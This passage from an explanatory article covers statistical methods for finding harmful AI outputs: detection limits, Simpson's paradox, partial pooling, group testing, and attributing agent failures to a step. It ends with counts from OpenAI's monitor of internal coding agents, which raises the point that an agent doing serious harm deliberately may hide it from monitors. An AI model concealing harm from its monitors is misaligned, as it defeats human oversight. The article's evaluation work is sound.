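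Other failures come from the method. An evaluator who looked only at the highest score in the pool would need it to exceed about 5.3 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and she would detect the harm less than 40% of the time. The average of all the scores would be only 2 standard deviations above its expected value. Counting the scores above 3 would reveal the same harm far more clearly. Donoho and Jin proved that when β is below 3/4, the highest score misses some harm that higher criticism detects, even in very large pools. The same is true of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which looks for individual outputs that stand out.

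Donoho and Kipnis point out that higher criticism can also fail when a large number of outputs are each affected very slightly. If all million scores rose by 0.003, their average would be 3 standard deviations too high, but the number of scores above any one threshold would be at most 2.4 standard deviations too high. Higher criticism would usually miss an excess that small.

A method can also fail to localise harmful outputs because it ignores how they are grouped. Suppose the million outputs came from 100,000 users with ten outputs each, and all 1,000 harmful outputs came from 100 of those users. The evaluator could add up each user's ten scores and divide the total by √10. The results for the other users would still follow the standard normal curve, but those for the 100 users would average 6.3. She could then identify about 98 of the 100 and wrongly flag about one other user. When she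 judged each score separately, she could find only 7 harmful outputs. If every harmful output came from a different user, adding up the scores would make the harmful outputs harder to detect, because combining each harmful score with nine harmless ones would reduce the shift from 2 to 0.6.

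## How can a raised rate be traced to its source?

An overall failure rate can rise even when the model fails less often at every kind of work. Suppose a company replaces one AI model with another and counts harmful actions per 100,000 tasks, both in chat and in agent work.

| | Rate in chat | Rate in agent work | Agent work as a share of tasks | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 200 | 10% | 29 |
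| New model | 8 | 160 | 30% | 54 |

The new model's rate is 20% lower in both chat and agent work, but 85% higher overall. The overall rate rose because agent work goes wrong 20 times as often as chat and now makes up a much larger share of the total. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

An evaluator can remove the effect of a changed task mix by applying both models' rates to the same mix. With the old mix, the new model's rate would be about 23 per 100,000 (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 160), against 29 for the old model. With the new mix, the old model's rate would be 67, against 54 for the new one. The new model's rate is 20% lower in both cases. The 54 is still the right figure for planning for the harm users will meet, but it isn't evidence against the new model.

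The choice of mix matters more when a model improves at one thing and gets worse at another. If the new model's chat rate were 12 instead of 8, its overall rate on the old mix would still be lower than the old model's, at 27 compared with 29. But a customer who only used chat would see a rate 20% higher than with the old model.

Comparing rates within groups of tasks can also hide a problem if the groups depend on what the model does. Suppose the new model starts an agent run for some requests that the old one would have answered in chat. For those requests, the rate has risen from 10 to 160 per 100,000, although the table shows an improvement in both columns. The evaluator should therefore group tasks by what the user asked for.

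The most closely matched comparison gives both models the same prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing models item by item, because noise that affects both answers to an item cancels out. Suppose the old model fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails on 120. If each model had its own set of prompts, the gap of 20 would be only 1.4 standard deviations. But if they had the same prompts and both failed on 90 of them, then the old model failed alone on 10 and the new one failed alone on 30. If the models were equally likely to fail, we would expect those 40 prompts to split evenly, and the actual split is 3.2 standard deviations from even. The evaluator can also start looking for the cause in the 30 prompts that only the new model failed.

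### Splitting the pool

If the rate is still too high after a fair comparison, the evaluator has to find where the excess comes from. Suspicion scores alone may not be enough, because below the identification boundary no method can use them to pick out most of the harmful outputs. She needs more information, and the easiest to get is usually what she already knows about each output, such as its language, topic or date.

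Suppose an analyst finds that 200 of 10,000 replies are harmful when the base rate predicts 100. The attributable fraction is 50%, so a harmful reply is as likely to be an ordinary case as part of the excess. She then splits the pool into 20 languages with 500 replies each, and expects five harmful replies in each language. If the whole excess is in one language, she will find about 105 there, and the attributable fraction for that language will be 95%. Nearly all the harmful replies in that language are then part of the excess, though she still can't prove what caused any particular one.

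If the excess is spread evenly, each language will have about 10 harmful replies instead of five. That is only 2.2 standard deviations above the expected count, so hardly any language would stand out after a correction for 20 comparisons. Language would then probably not be the source, and she could split the pool by something else. Each new split is another chance to find a pattern that isn't there, so she should confirm any suspect group on fresh outputs.

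### Small groups that borrow from the whole

Splitting a pool more finely leaves less data in each group. Suppose about 1% of replies across many topics are harmful. In one topic, 3 of 50 replies are harmful (6%), and in another, 60 of 2,000 are (3%). The smaller topic has the higher rate, but that rate depends on only three replies.

Partial pooling deals with this by moving each group's rate towards the average for all groups, and it moves small groups furthest. The evaluator first estimates how much the true rates vary between topics. If they typically differ from the 1% average by about 0.7 percentage points, she should add 200 hypothetical replies to each topic, two of them harmful. The small topic's estimate becomes (3 + 2)/(50 + 200), or 2.0%, and the large topic's becomes (60 + 2)/(2,000 + 200), or 2.8%. She should therefore probably look at the large topic first.

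UK AISI's *HiBayES* is a statistical framework, with software, for analysing AI evaluations in this way. It fits models with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within a whole test. The institute developed it partly because evaluators often have little data from agent tests, since a single task sometimes costs hundreds of dollars to solve. It also works with groups of different sizes, whereas comparing averages in the usual way can require evaluators to discard some results or pad out others.

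In one of its three trials, UK AISI analysed four language models on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. The models tended to solve a task either every time or never. A statistical model that allowed for this overdispersion fitted the results better than a simple binomial one. All three trials measured capabilities on public tests, so they don't show how well the framework works for harms that occur a few times in 100,000 replies.

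Hong and colleagues used partial pooling across the five tasks in their biology trial, with a model that also allowed for differences in participants' skill. They chose this model over one that treated the tasks separately by comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fitting.

Partial pooling can hide the group an evaluator is looking for. If the small topic really produces harmful replies 6% of the time, an estimate of 2.0% makes it look fairly ordinary. She can avoid this by collecting more replies on any small topic with a high raw rate. If she had 500 replies and 30 were harmful, the estimate would rise to 4.6%.

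The method doesn't solve Simpson's paradox by itself either. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that HiBayES doesn't explicitly model the mix of tasks a system handles in use. An evaluator who wants an overall rate for real users still has to weight the groups by how often those users need them.

### Sampling the same prompt again

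Once the evaluator has a suspicious group, she can look for individual prompts with a high elicitation probability. The original pool may have only one reply to each prompt, so she has to collect new replies.

Suppose five of 1,000 prompts produce a harmful reply half the time, and the other 995 do so 0.5% of the time. Sampling one reply to each prompt will give about seven or eight harmful replies, two or three from the risky prompts and five from ordinary ones. To tell them apart, an evaluator can sample each prompt that gave a harmful reply another 20 times. A risky prompt will produce about 10 more harmful replies, while an ordinary one will usually produce none. If she counts a prompt as risky when at least three of the 20 replies are harmful, she will misclassify either kind of prompt at most about once in 5,000 cases.

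That second stage takes only about 150 replies, but it misses about half of the risky prompts, because they happened to produce a harmless reply the first time. If she started with five replies to every prompt, she would catch 97% of the risky ones, but the first stage would take 5,000 replies instead of 1,000.

### Testing outputs in batches

An evaluator can use group testing on outputs. The economist Robert Dorfman proposed this procedure in 1943 as a cheaper way to screen American recruits for syphilis. A laboratory would mix blood from several men and test the mixture. A negative result would clear all of them with one test, and after a positive result the laboratory would test each man separately.

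With a harmful rate of *p* and batches of *b* outputs, the average number of tests per output is

1/*b* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*b*

The average number of tests per output is 1/*b*, its share of the batch test, plus the probability that its batch contains something harmful, in which case each output in the batch is tested again by itself. If 1% of outputs are harmful, batches of 11 need about 0.2 tests per output, or roughly 2,000 tests for 10,000 outputs.

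| Harmful rate | Best batch size | Tests per output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.06 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 0.02 |

Batching saves no tests when more than about 31% of outputs are harmful, because too many batches are positive. The calculation assumes that harmful outputs are scattered at random. If they come in clusters and the evaluator puts related outputs in the same batch, fewer batches will be positive and she will need even fewer tests.

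Batching may not save money when the outputs are text. A laboratory can test mixed blood for the price of one sample, but a judging model has to read every word in the batch, and the developer usually pays by the amount of text. For 10,000 outputs at a 1% rate, the judge would read all 10,000 in batches and then about 1,050 of them again. Batching makes more sense when one check can cover many outputs. For example, an evaluator could run 11 programs together on an isolated computer and watch for any attempt to contact an outside server.

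Batching also changes the judge's errors. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% on both batches and single outputs, and its mistakes are independent. Reading 10,000 outputs one at a time, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones. With batches of 11, it would wrongly flag only about nine, but it would catch only 81 harmful ones, because it has to notice each one twice, once in its batch and once on its own.

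A long batch could make the judge less sensitive, though, if one harmful sentence is easy to overlook among ten harmless replies. If its sensitivity on batches fell to 60%, the judge would catch only 54 of the 100. An evaluator can measure this sensitivity by adding outputs known to be harmful to otherwise harmless batches.

### Which agent, and which step?

An agent's run can contain dozens of steps, and a person who knows that the run went wrong may still have to read all of them to find out why. This is harder when several agents share a task, for example when one searches the web, one writes code and one coordinates the others. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the agent and step at fault.

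Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a test set of 184 failures from 127 systems of this kind. They wanted to find the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them.

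The researchers then tried three ways of using GPT-4o as the judge. It could read the whole run at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the run contained the error. Reading the whole run worked best for naming the agent, and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for choosing a step at random.

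These results suggest that batching can make a judge less accurate. When GPT-4o read the whole run at once, it found the exact step where the mistake occurred in only 8.7% of failures. The evidence is indirect because the judge had to locate the mistake, while a judge in group testing only has to detect whether there is one.

Another weakness of repeated halving is that one wrong choice discards the right answer. On the longer runs, which averaged about 52 steps, it takes about six choices to reach a single step, and the method found the right step 6.9% of the time. Assuming each choice was equally reliable, the judge picked the correct half only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

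### What the methods of 2026 can do

Newer methods do much better on the same failures. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps and traces their effects through the run before choosing one as the source of the failure. In one example, a web-browsing agent found a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 a second agent compared two rankings and left out a film that was in the table, and at step 19 the system gave the wrong count. The method correctly chose step 16, where the system misused correct information it already had.

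With the model GLM-5.2, this method named the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the exact step in 52.7%. When the same model simply read the whole run, it found the exact step in only 17.9%, so most of the improvement came from the method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that larger models weren't consistently better when simply asked to name the step, and that commercial models asked the same way did only modestly better than much smaller open ones on the longer runs.

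*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and works backwards through the handoffs between agents. It gives the judge detailed records of the connected steps and only a brief outline of the rest. The table compares these methods with *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small statistical model on the words in each step.

| Method | Test set | Average steps per run | Right agent | Exact step |
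|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result for each | Who&When | 22 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 22 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 22 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro | 6 | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant | 27 | not reported | 27.1% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 156 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

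The table doesn't rank the methods fairly, because the test conditions differed. For example, Luo and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA, and the agent figure for Who&When Pro covers only runs with several agents. But the table does show how much accuracy depends on the kind of failure. Researchers inserted the errors in Who&When Pro, whereas the failures in TraceElephant arose naturally. The accuracy of Duan and colleagues' method fell from 90.9% on Who&When Pro to 27.1% on TraceElephant.

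Part of that fall is due to length, since picking the right step from six is easier than picking it from 27. Duan and colleagues also had 6,257 inserted failures to learn from and only 218 natural ones. But training can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues' method doesn't learn from labelled failures and it also did better on inserted errors. It found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 runs from Who&When Pro, compared with 52.7% of the natural failures in Who&When.

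A learned method may also fail on systems it hasn't seen. Duan and colleagues trained their method with one agent framework (the software that organizes the agents) left out at a time. It found the exact step in 49.0% of the runs from the left-out frameworks, slightly below the 49.4% it would have gotten by always naming the last step.

An evaluator may not need the exact step, since a person could quickly read a short list of candidates. On CatchBench, a set of 126 natural failures, Duan and colleagues' method ranked the right step first 37.5% of the time and in its top three 77.8% of the time. But on the very long runs of LongRCA, Luo and colleagues' best method came within five steps of the labelled error only 36.2% of the time.

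### When later steps look worse

These mistakes happen partly because the first error may look harmless while its consequences are obvious. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover from an irrelevant page. A judge that scores each step separately is likely to blame one of the failed attempts to recover.

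The method first measures how unusual each step looks inside a language model. It then raises an earlier step's score if unusual later steps depended heavily on it, estimating that dependence from how much the model attends to the earlier text. It needs labels for faulty steps only in a small set used to choose its settings. Using a 9-billion-parameter model with no access to the correct answers, it found the exact faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter Who&When runs and 34.5% of the longer ones.

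Another reason is that a failure may not have one correct source. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 runs and disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. If an agent starts by writing code when it could have searched the web, one expert may call that the mistake and another may consider it a reasonable start.

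In and colleagues conclude that scores on earlier tests were low because the tests accepted only one right answer, not because the models were weak. That is probably only part of the explanation. Exact-step accuracy on Who&When rose from 14.2% to 52.7% with the same single label for each failure, so the early methods were also missing errors that a better method could find. Still, because experts disagree, a method marked wrong may have named a step that some of them would accept.

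The answer also depends on what counts as the source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have saved it. For example, an agent might misread a date at step 5 and skip a routine check at step 20. An engineer who wants to prevent misreadings should look at step 5, but one who wants to stop mistakes from reaching users may get more from fixing the check.

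### Checking a suspected step

To test whether a step was a decisive error, an evaluator can correct it and rerun the rest. But agents behave partly at random, so one successful rerun is weak evidence. The evaluator also needs a base rate, which is how often the run succeeds when she restarts it from the same point without the correction. If 6 of 20 uncorrected reruns succeed and 15 of 20 corrected ones do, the difference is about 3.2 standard errors, which is good evidence that the step mattered.

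Luo and colleagues say they haven't yet tested their method this way. Deng and colleagues tested theirs less directly, by using its diagnoses to improve the written instructions that agents follow. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original procedure for improving the instructions. The diagnoses were therefore useful overall, though many may still have been wrong.

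Attributions can also be more reliable when pooled than individually. On the longer Who&When runs, all three of the original methods identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures, despite their poor results on single runs. Suppose one of four agents causes 50% of failures, two cause 20% each and the last causes 10%. A method that picks the right agent 70% of the time and otherwise picks another at random would attribute 40%, 22%, 22% and 16% of failures to them. The differences are smaller, but the order is the same. If the method's mistakes all fell on one agent, such as the last to act, the order could change.

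All these test sets contain only runs already known to have failed. In safety monitoring, the evaluator first has to find the bad runs. If a monitor catches 80% of them and attribution finds the right step in half of those, she will have the right step for only 40% of the bad runs. The monitor will also flag some harmless runs, and a method that always names a step will wrongly blame one in those too.

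### OpenAI's thousand alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI published counts from a system that uses a language model to monitor the coding agents OpenAI's staff use. The system had reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is about five moderate alerts per 100,000 runs if it reviewed 20 million runs, or a little over one if it reviewed 80 million.

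Unlike a rate alone, this kind of funnel leads reviewers to particular runs. They can then split the alerts by team, task or model version to see whether 1,000 alerts come from 1,000 unrelated problems or from a few faulty setups. But the counts don't show whether the rate is too high, because they come with no base rate. To work out the true rate, reviewers would also need to know how many alerts were false and how many bad runs the monitor missed. A stricter monitor could have raised several times as many alerts about the same agents.

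The absence of top-level alerts is also less reassuring than the number of runs suggests. For 20 million independent runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 top-level alerts per 10 million runs, or three in the whole pool. If the monitor caught only one in ten of the worst runs, that limit would correspond to about 30 such runs. The monitor may well be least sensitive to those runs, because an agent deliberately doing serious harm would have a reason to hide it.
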